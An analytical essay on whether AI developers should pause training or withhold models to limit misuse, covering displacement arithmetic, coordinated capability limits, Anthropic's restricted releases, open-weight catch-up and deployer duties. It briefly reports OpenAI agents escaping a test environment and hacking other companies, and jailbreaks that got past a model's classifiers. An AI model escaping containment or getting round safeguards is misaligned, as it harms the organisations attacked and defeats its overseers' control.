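How much research and influence a company loses by pausing depends mostly on how long it pauses. A company that stops training can still study its existing models and build better safeguards. After a year or two those models may be too weak to reveal the problems of newer ones, and Karnofsky expects that rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. But influence makes the world safer only if the company uses it. Williams and Freund argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should press harder for strong regulation, and that Anthropic does less than its own reasoning implies it should, though they acknowledge that the politics are difficult. Even a developer with little research or influence can say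 that both are too valuable to lose.

### How displacement decides the result

When one developer stops serving attackers, the effect on safety depends heavily on where they go instead. In an invented example, people make 100 attempts to misuse AI for a catastrophic attack. Developer A receives 40, of which 10% succeed, and its rivals receive 60, of which 30% succeed. That makes 4 successes through A and 18 through its rivals, or 22 in all.

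Suppose A pauses and takes its models out of service. If its 40 would-be attackers give up, only the rivals' 18 successful attacks remain. If all 40 turn to the rivals, 12 succeed and the total rises to 30.

The result between these extremes depends on displacement, the share of blocked attempts that move to another developer's model. If displacement is *d*, the number of successes after the pause is 18 + 12*d*. This is below 22 only when *d* is less than one third. More generally, a pause reduces successful misuse when

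displacement < A's success rate ÷ rivals' success rate

In the example, that is 10% divided by 30%. A's share of all attempts affects how much difference the pause makes, but not whether it helps or harms. The real rate of displacement is hard to measure, because a developer that bans an account cannot see where the user goes next.

The better A's safeguards are, the less displacement it takes to make a pause harmful. By the same arithmetic, a careless developer's pause makes the world safer. If A's rivals paused instead and all 60 of their attempts moved to A, total successes would fall from 22 to 10. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only for a developer that is safer than the companies that would take over its users.

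Changing the invented numbers gives very different answers:

| Case | Successes before the pause | After, if no attempts move | After, if all move | Displacement at which the pause helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 22 | 18 | 30 | Below one third |
| A has excellent safeguards, and 2% of attempts on its models succeed | 18.8 | 18 | 30 | Below one fifteenth |
| A cannot protect a powerful new model, and 40% of attempts on it succeed | 34 | 18 | 30 | Any |
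| Most attackers already choose the weakest model, and A receives only 5 attempts | 29 | 28.5 | 30 | Below one third |
| Only A's model has the necessary capability, and 1% of attempts on rivals' models succeed | 4.6 | 0.6 | 1 | Any |

The case of the unprotected model is closest to what Anthropic's old promise covered, so the relevant success rate is the new model's rather than its well-protected predecessors'. If the new model is more capable than anything rivals offer and has weak safeguards, withholding it helps even if every attacker switches to a rival's model. A could also keep offering its older models, which would give fewer attackers a reason to switch. In practice, Anthropic would probably release a new model with at least its existing protections, so the true success rate would fall between the rates for the protected and unprotected models.

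When attackers already choose the model with the weakest safeguards, A's pause makes the world hardly any safer or more dangerous. A's own safeguards don't do much to stop these attackers either, which is a strong reason to improve the protections on everyone else's models.

By contrast, when a leading developer has a unique capability, its pause prevents most of the attacks that would have succeeded, even if all the attackers try other models. The benefit lasts until a rival offers the same capability, which sometimes happens quickly.

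These sums count every success as equally bad, although a single engineered pandemic could do more harm than all the others combined. They also hold the success rates fixed, but A might use the pause to build safeguards that save lives later, or a reckless rival might use it to win A's customers and the money to train a stronger model.

### A pause as an alarm

The example leaves out what other people might learn from a pause. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic could have prompted action on the collective problem. Companies can issue warnings at no cost, and sceptics may dismiss them as advertising, but a decision to give up revenue is harder to dismiss.

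The possible gain is large. Suppose the alarm led to a law that brought every developer's safeguards up to A's standard, and A then returned to the market. Only 10 of the 100 attempts would succeed, fewer than A could achieve by pausing alone. If half of A's attempts move to its rivals during the pause, 24 succeed without a law. A one-in-seven chance of the law would then bring the expected number back down to 22, and any better chance would make the pause worthwhile. If all of A's attempts move, the chance of a law has to exceed 40%.

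Karnofsky thought a pause by one developer was unlikely to help in the political climate of early 2026. Anthropic would probably have had to pause before it could prove the danger to others, and he expected this to make the company look deluded and encourage its rivals. People might also take the next warning less seriously.

He also argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose ending it, since nobody can suspect it of doing so only because it is losing. Rivals are also more likely to accept a pause backed by regulation if they don't expect to win without one. A company that has already dropped out of the race has less to bargain with.

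The events of summer 2026 partly support him. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs. Axios reports that this rattled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Eight days later Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that staff at the leading companies had asked the US government to help them build the tools to slow AI development. The timing does not prove that the break-in led to the appeal, but a break-in is easier for non-experts to understand than an ambiguous biology test. Waiting for a clear incident is dangerous, however, because with a pandemic weapon the first incident may be the catastrophe. A pause would be most useful as an alarm if a company had strong evidence of such a danger and could show it to others before anyone was hurt.

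Karnofsky accepts that a company might be right to pause alone in circumstances that could plausibly arise, and not only because of the consequences. It may have moral reasons to avoid taking part in something dangerous even if others will do it anyway. The decision would depend on the politics of the moment, the evidence available and who would find it convincing. He has written a private document about such circumstances but has very little confidence that he could turn them into a reliable rule. That doubt is a fair objection to an automatic trigger but a weaker one to publishing the circumstances, because a list need not bind the company, and outsiders could use it to ask whether the company should pause.

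### Could the prediction make itself true?

If every developer assumes the others won't stop, none will, which confirms the assumption. Anthropic was the first to promise a pause, so critics feared that withdrawing the promise would signal to other developers that racing was acceptable.

Karnofsky replies that giving up a promise to stop does not commit Anthropic to continuing. He would not want it to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause, voluntary or compulsory, looked possible. He also thinks it was better to change the policy early and explain why than to abandon it at the last moment, which would have taught other companies that they can drop such promises as soon as they become inconvenient. Regulators might take the change as proof that companies' recommendations carry no commitment, or conclude that they cannot leave safety to the companies. Karnofsky thinks both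 conclusions are largely true.

His reply does not fully answer the objection. Rivals cannot see what Anthropic would do if a joint pause looked possible, and whether one looks possible depends partly on what leading companies say they would do. There is modest evidence that one company's openness can prompt another's. When Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements in November, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said this was more than Anthropic had done, and about two weeks later Anthropic published its own measurements. Releasing a graph is a much smaller step than stopping work, so this is only weak evidence about how rivals would respond to a pause.

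### Pausing together

A developer could promise to pause if the others do, which would greatly reduce the danger of falling behind. Anthropic has adopted a cautious version of this idea, saying it will follow its own recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Williams and Freund also welcome Anthropic's promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective protections, provided the costs are comparable.

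However, if two companies each promise to stop when the other does, both can keep their word while neither stops. They need a starting signal, such as a date, a test result or a decision by an outside authority, and each needs to know whether the other has stopped. Karnofsky says it is very hard to learn how well competitors protect their models, or even how capable those models are, especially while the models are in training or used only inside the company. He regards Anthropic's conditional commitments as a statement of intent, not a robust solution. A company could adopt the stricter rule of pausing unless it has evidence that others are acting safely, but he fears this would commit it to a very costly step that nobody thought wise.

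Several leading figures have nonetheless called for ways to stop together. According to Axios, on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The Decoder notes that the staff appeal in July asked only for the ability to brake if necessary, not for a pause. Its signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate do not exist yet.

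A law that binds every developer would directly address the problem of rivals, at least within one country. Anthropic wants outside judges for every frontier developer's safety arguments, and it wants countries to align their rules so that they don't compete by weakening them. Lehane asks the US Congress for mandatory national requirements and wants shared international standards for when development should slow or stop. By mid-July, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation of the frontier, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In the same five weeks, the US government twice stepped in to restrict or delay access to frontier models, so it evidently can impose a delay.

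Even a good national law would leave gaps. Lehane wants the requirements to apply only to the handful of well-funded companies with the most capable systems, yet he expects models from around the world, including open-weight ones, to approach today's frontier. Attackers could switch to those models, just as they could to a rival company's.

Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that he would have the whole world pause immediately if the decision were his, but he worried about such gaps. Researchers might move to countries that hadn't paused. If a government banned large training runs but companies kept improving their methods, progress might leap ahead once the ban ended. He still thought a US statute against training models beyond the existing frontier would probably do good, even before other countries joined, because it would show them how seriously the United States took the threat. He thought a pause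 by executive order would do harm if it was poorly enforced and the next president was likely to cancel it. He held both views with little confidence. If he is right, how long a pause lasts may matter as much as how many countries join it.

### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a middle course between a private promise and a law. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable "superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of limits and have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. This resembles Anthropic's original promise, except that all the leading companies would face the same limits, so no careful company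 would have to stop alone.

OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Its perplexity is 2 if it always gives the correct piece a probability of one half, and 4 if that probability is always one quarter, so a lower score means better prediction. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

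Pachocki had set out the technical case about a week earlier. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting new transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he could not say what they would be. He proposed that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This might be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

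Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many standard tests have become obsolete. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers it a better basis for limits than computing power, because much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently. A cap on perplexity would catch efficiency gains that improve prediction, which a cap on computing power would miss.

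But companies cannot compare their published scores directly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. Smaller pieces are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a fixed limit than they are. Developers could instead measure performance per character on the same texts, but they would first have to agree on the texts.

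A more serious difficulty is that pretraining is only one source of capability. Companies then improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, so a limit on loss alone would have applied equally to both. But their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

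In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress such a limit would not stop. Among open-weight models that reason before answering, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a perfectly enforced limit would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly because companies under a limit would put more effort into the methods it didn't restrict.

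Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied to OpenAI on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offers to work on shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, and he notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the time before the limit loosened to find better ways to train models. These are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, but they do not justify rejecting agreed limits altogether. Pachocki had proposed combining perplexity with other measurements.

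One alternative is to limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to separate that work from safety research and serving customers. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let companies relabel capability research. Their approach would cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but someone would have to inspect how each company used its computers.

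OpenAI has not settled who would verify compliance with its own proposal either. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh for a first proposal, and Kaplan's reply shows that at least one major rival is willing to discuss the details. But without a specific limit, an inspector and a penalty, each company would still have to trust its competitors, which is the problem the agreement is supposed to solve.

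Even a complete agreement of this kind would only partly prevent misuse. Pachocki's milestone concerns whether people can monitor what models do, and Kaplan's stated aim is to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. Neither is a test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. Anthropic has been unable to rule out that danger since May 2025, so models well below any future limit may already pose it and need safeguards now.

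## Withholding a model or a capability

A developer can withhold a finished model by not releasing it, or by limiting who may use it or what it will do. Unlike a company that has stopped training, the developer can keep building the next model and use the withheld one itself. It therefore gives up much less than it would by pausing, which helps explain why companies withheld models several times in 2026. Withholding and pausing overlap when a company holds back a finished model until it can protect the model.

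A company can also withhold a capability selectively, giving it to defenders but not to attackers, if it can tell the two apart.

### From no release to closed weights

If a developer withholds a model from everyone, outsiders cannot misuse it unless they steal the weights or have help from an insider. But legitimate users lose its benefits, and independent researchers cannot check the developer's claims about it. Defenders also lose the chance to use it to find weaknesses before attackers do, so they may be no better prepared when another company releases an equally capable model.

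A developer that withholds a model from the public can preserve some of its benefit by giving it to selected defenders. In cybersecurity, the obvious candidates are the organisations that maintain widely used software, because one repair protects everyone who installs it. Everyone else has to wait for access, including hospitals and small firms with few security staff. The arrangement can fail if someone steals a partner's account or a partner's employee misuses the model, and every new partner adds to that risk. It also lets a private company decide whose systems get protection first.

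Under verified access, anyone may apply, and the developer unlocks sensitive abilities for applicants who show who they are and what work they do. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply for the company's most capable model through separate programmes. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws. Verification keeps out casual attackers and leaves a record of who did what. It also takes legitimate users' time and some of their privacy. Anthropic, for example, keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. An identity check can't establish intent, and someone may steal a genuine researcher's password, or the researcher may sell access.

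A developer can let everyone use a model but block requests on certain topics. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, the public version, classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they find one, a less capable model answers instead and Anthropic tells the user.

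Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that less than 5% of sessions were affected on average. The effect was very uneven because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology. An August update, described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), cut the biology interruptions by about 85%, mostly for questions about health and education. Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for research or drug development. Harmless and harmful work in these fields can look the same. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

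Blocking fails when someone disguises a request or finds a jailbreak. Anthropic therefore also blocks many requests that it believes are harmless, so that a trick that gets slightly past the filter is unlikely to reach anything dangerous. Before the launch, outsiders in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Fable 5 complied with none of another outside tester's harmful single-message requests on cyberattacks. These are good results, but Anthropic reported them itself, and it expects that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

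The mildest form of withholding is to offer a model to everyone but keep its weights closed. The developer keeps controls that it would lose in an open release, and outsiders cannot remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it. But legitimate users lose much of what open weights offer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the advantages: users can keep their data private, adapt the model to particular tasks, and rely on a version that the developer cannot change or retire. Open models are also often cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost $46 to run with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and about $85 with an Anthropic model that got about as far.

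Open models can help defenders too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

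Keeping a model's weights closed offers incomplete protection even if nobody steals them. Rivals can train their own model on its answers, a practice called distillation, and the copy may have no safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Z.ai, Minimax, Alibaba and DeepSeek of illicit distillation.

### From Mythos Preview to the June order

Anthropic tried several of these forms within a few months. Garrity (2026), writing for the security company VulnCheck, reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders a new model called Claude Mythos Preview. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software received it first. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview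 Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before issued such a document without putting the model on sale.

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, Anthropic said it was withholding the model because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse that could cause severe harm. On 2 June, it extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

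One week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic attributed the change to its new classifiers and said it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. It released Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards, only to Glasswing partners. The company had used the delay to build protections as well as to give defenders a head start.

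The public release lasted three days. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models stayed available.

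The letter gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fortune wrote that the method exposed Mythos's underlying cyber capabilities. Anthropic denies this. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the same exploitation task to eight other models, including some much weaker ones and an open-weight one, and that all of them succeeded.

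If those tests are right, the withdrawal denied attackers very little. Customers lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, and defenders who were using Mythos 5's predecessor to repair critical software lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. Nationality is also a poor guide to intent. The order excluded foreign security teams but could have let an American criminal keep access. The government still had reason for caution, because nobody can know on the day a jailbreak is discovered what else it might make possible.

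On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more ordinary programming work. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

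Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Their draft has four criteria: how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Such a scale might have prevented or shortened the June dispute. Under the first criterion, however, a jailbreak of Anthropic's model counts as less serious each time another company releases a capable model with weak safeguards.

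OpenAI faced a milder version of the same intervention. Fortune reports that the government at first told it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to selected trusted partners.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Fortune described it as a Mythos-level model arriving months ahead of schedule. If its hacking ability had matched that of Mythos, the restrictions on Mythos would have lost most of their purpose in a little over three months.

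Government testers found Kimi K3 less capable at cyberattacks than the leading models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main tests. In the first, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most capable models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

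But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result shows only that the model can attack small, poorly protected systems once someone has given it a way in. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. With those safeguards on, an attacker would be choosing between Kimi K3 and stronger models that refuse to help, and might well prefer Kimi K3.

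Moonshot went on to publish the weights, as The Decoder reported, which made the release irreversible.

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai used the time to test it with vetted security partners, then released the weights publicly. Two weeks is long enough to find an obvious fault in a model's safeguards or warn a few software companies, but too short for most organisations to repair their systems.

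### Withholding a discovery

A developer may also withhold something its model has found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

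Other evidence supports the announcement. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Like the companies, the agency saw no immediate threat. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. According to the Financial Times, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

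The case for secrecy is stronger here than for most models, because no company can monitor or recall a method of attack after it is published. Defenders can also act without the details, since replacement standards already exist. But secrecy makes their work harder. An organisation with thousands of systems cannot tell which ones are most urgent, and independent cryptographers cannot check how serious the problem is.

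The secret may not last long either. If two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third may too, and everyone now knows from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies could hardly have avoided revealing this, since organisations need a reason to make an expensive change early.

### How much time withholding buys

In each of these cases, the protection lasts only until someone else has an equal capability without equivalent safeguards. Researchers estimate this period by measuring how far open-weight models lag behind the closed frontier. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks, though AISI considers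 the comparison on long attacks weaker because it rests on fewer tests.

The latest figure, from the research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of 16 October 2026, with GLM-5.3 the strongest open model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the two results do not show that the gap has widened again. Epoch AI found that the lag in general AI capability has averaged only four months since January.

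By Epoch's figure, GLM-5.3 had roughly the hacking ability of the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. If the lag stayed the same, an open model equal to Mythos Preview would appear around October or November. It could take longer. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

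Withholding a model or capability mainly affects who has it before rivals catch up. A few months in which only defenders have it can be very valuable, if they use those months well. Withholding does little to delay rivals, except by giving them fewer answers to learn from.

### What defenders did with the time

Defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. By 22 May, about six weeks into Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Anthropic model.

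Progress was much slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Human experts had checked 1,752 of these by late May. About nine in ten were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

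In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised how few flaws had been repaired and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not explain in detail. Anthropic replies that most flaws were still within the 90 days that the industry normally allows before publication, and that some repairs go unannounced, but it accepts that the low number also reflects a shortage of people to do the work. Garrity gives some support to the complaint about openness, having found that Anthropic did not update its public list of reported flaws from 22 May until the project was nearly five months old. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests suggest otherwise, because Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

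A security fix protects users only once they install it, and publishing it can help attackers, who may be able to work out the original flaw from the change. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Fixes that defenders make with a withheld model can therefore help attackers who have a weaker, open model, unless updates reach users quickly. Anthropic advises software companies to release fixes sooner and organisations to spend less time testing them before installation.

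Staff shortages and slow updates waste part of the time gained by withholding a model. A developer could make better use of that time by paying people to repair open-source software. Anthropic has begun supporting maintainers through a partnership that helps them sort through the reports they receive.

### How much attackers would gain

Withholding a capability is justified only if the capability would help attackers. The evidence on whether AI models help people make biological weapons is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. Both attempted a set of tasks resembling the work of producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the other group, which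 was not a significant difference.

The trial is good evidence that a chatbot from 2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it does not show that the models were useless. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the group with AI did somewhat better on most of the tasks. A later analysis of the combined results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

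It is weaker evidence about the models that companies now withhold. Anthropic judged in August 2026 that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user, and that it outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks. In one test, models of this class were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The test used harmless viruses that carry gene therapies. These tests were done on a computer, and Hong's trial shows that such ability may be of little help to a beginner in a laboratory. But Anthropic is now also worried about well-resourced attackers, who already have people with laboratory skills.

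The uncertainty supports narrow restrictions on the most dangerous biology more than blocking almost the whole subject. The time gained by withholding a model is also harder to use in biology, because a software update can't protect people from a pathogen. Vaccines and better outbreak detection may take longer to develop than an open model takes to catch up. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

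On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found nothing new in their methods, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

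Restricting Mythos could not have stopped the attackers who used open models. It may have kept the attacks from becoming more sophisticated, but the agency's findings cannot show what would have happened if everyone had had access. Resold access is a different problem because the requests still go through an account opened with a developer or a company that offers its models. Either company may be able to notice that someone other than the approved customer is using the account.

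## What deployers can and cannot prevent

A deployer usually knows its customers better than the model's developer does, and it may notice when activity on an account becomes unusual. That is the main reason for giving deployers a large share of the duty to prevent misuse.

### The case for responsibility downstream

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can seldom judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how someone will use it. In phishing, for example, a fraudster's email persuades the victim to click on a link or open an attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor found in their own small tests that language models could write persuasive emails tailored to particular people. But the email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which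 isn't part of the model's input, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

They reason the same way about biological weapons. Much of the difficulty is practical, such as growing cells without killing them or becoming infected. Most of the questions an attacker would ask are about general biology, so a model that could never help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A propagandist can hide the purpose of a request just as easily by asking for an accurate summary of the news and adding the misleading context afterwards.

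Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Companies can also review an account's history, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an investigator can read hundreds of queries together and may be able to compare them with an attack that has already happened. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

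Barrett and colleagues argue that a company's duties should depend on its information and abilities, and they list separate tasks for developers and deployers. The developer tests for dangerous capabilities, identifies foreseeable misuse, takes precautions against it and tells deployers what they need to know. The deployer manages the risks of its own product, asks the developer for any missing information, and reports serious flaws and incidents, including near misses. Neither can avoid a task by staying ignorant, because its duties also depend on the abilities it could reasonably develop.

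A deployer with a narrow product can also block whole subjects that its users don't need. A company that sells an assistant for tax returns can block all of biology and lose almost nothing, whereas blocking most of biology in a general-purpose model hampers the biologists who use it, as Anthropic found with Fable 5. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the principle of the "least cost avoider", which places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For many specialised products, that is the deployer.

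However, deployers do not necessarily control the defences outside the model. For example, the scanner that catches a phishing email usually belongs to the victim's email provider. An attacker who hides their purpose from the model can also often hide it from the deployer.

Parts of the essay are also dated. In 2024 people mostly used models to answer questions or write text. An AI agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has the whole fraud in its context, so it has much more reason to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor also played down the danger of models explaining how to create pathogens, because that information was readily available online. This is less reassuring now that Anthropic's models outperform experts on some complex biological tasks.

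### What a deployer can do

A deployer can start at sign-up by checking the customer's identity, confirming that their business exists, and asking what they plan to do. It can also keep the most sensitive functions for customers it knows well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes such controls in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) and says that downstream companies may also be able to use some of its members' other safeguards, such as classifiers and user monitoring.

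The deployer also decides what the model can access. An assistant that can only read a calendar is far less useful to an attacker than one that can run programs, send email and log in to other systems. A deployer can give the assistant an account with limited permissions, run it in an isolated environment, and require a person's approval before it does anything irreversible. These limits have an advantage over refusals because they don't depend on the model's judgement. If a jailbroken model tries to delete a database, it will fail unless its account has permission to do so.

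Monitoring accounts works best where normal use is predictable. Two hundred questions about power station control systems would stand out on a travel website, but might not among the millions of requests a developer receives, some of them from engineers who run power stations.

When a deployer finds an attack, it can close the attacker's account and tell the developer, which may be able to protect every other product that uses the model. But a report may reveal the deployer's own mistakes, and customers may leave if they learn of them. Deployers therefore have a reason to keep quiet unless the law or the developer's contract requires a report.

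### What a deployer usually lacks

A company that uses a model through an interface cannot retrain it. If the model too readily gives information about pathogens, the deployer can add a filter or switch to another model, but only the developer can fix the model itself.

The deployer also usually can't find out how dangerous the model is. Testing for help with biological weapons takes specialists and may require a version of the model without its safeguards, and a hospital or small software company has neither. Williams and colleagues warn that if many more companies had to argue formally that their models are safe, there might be too few experts to write the arguments, and regulators might lack the time to examine each one properly. Their warning is about companies that modify models, but it applies even more strongly to companies that only use them.

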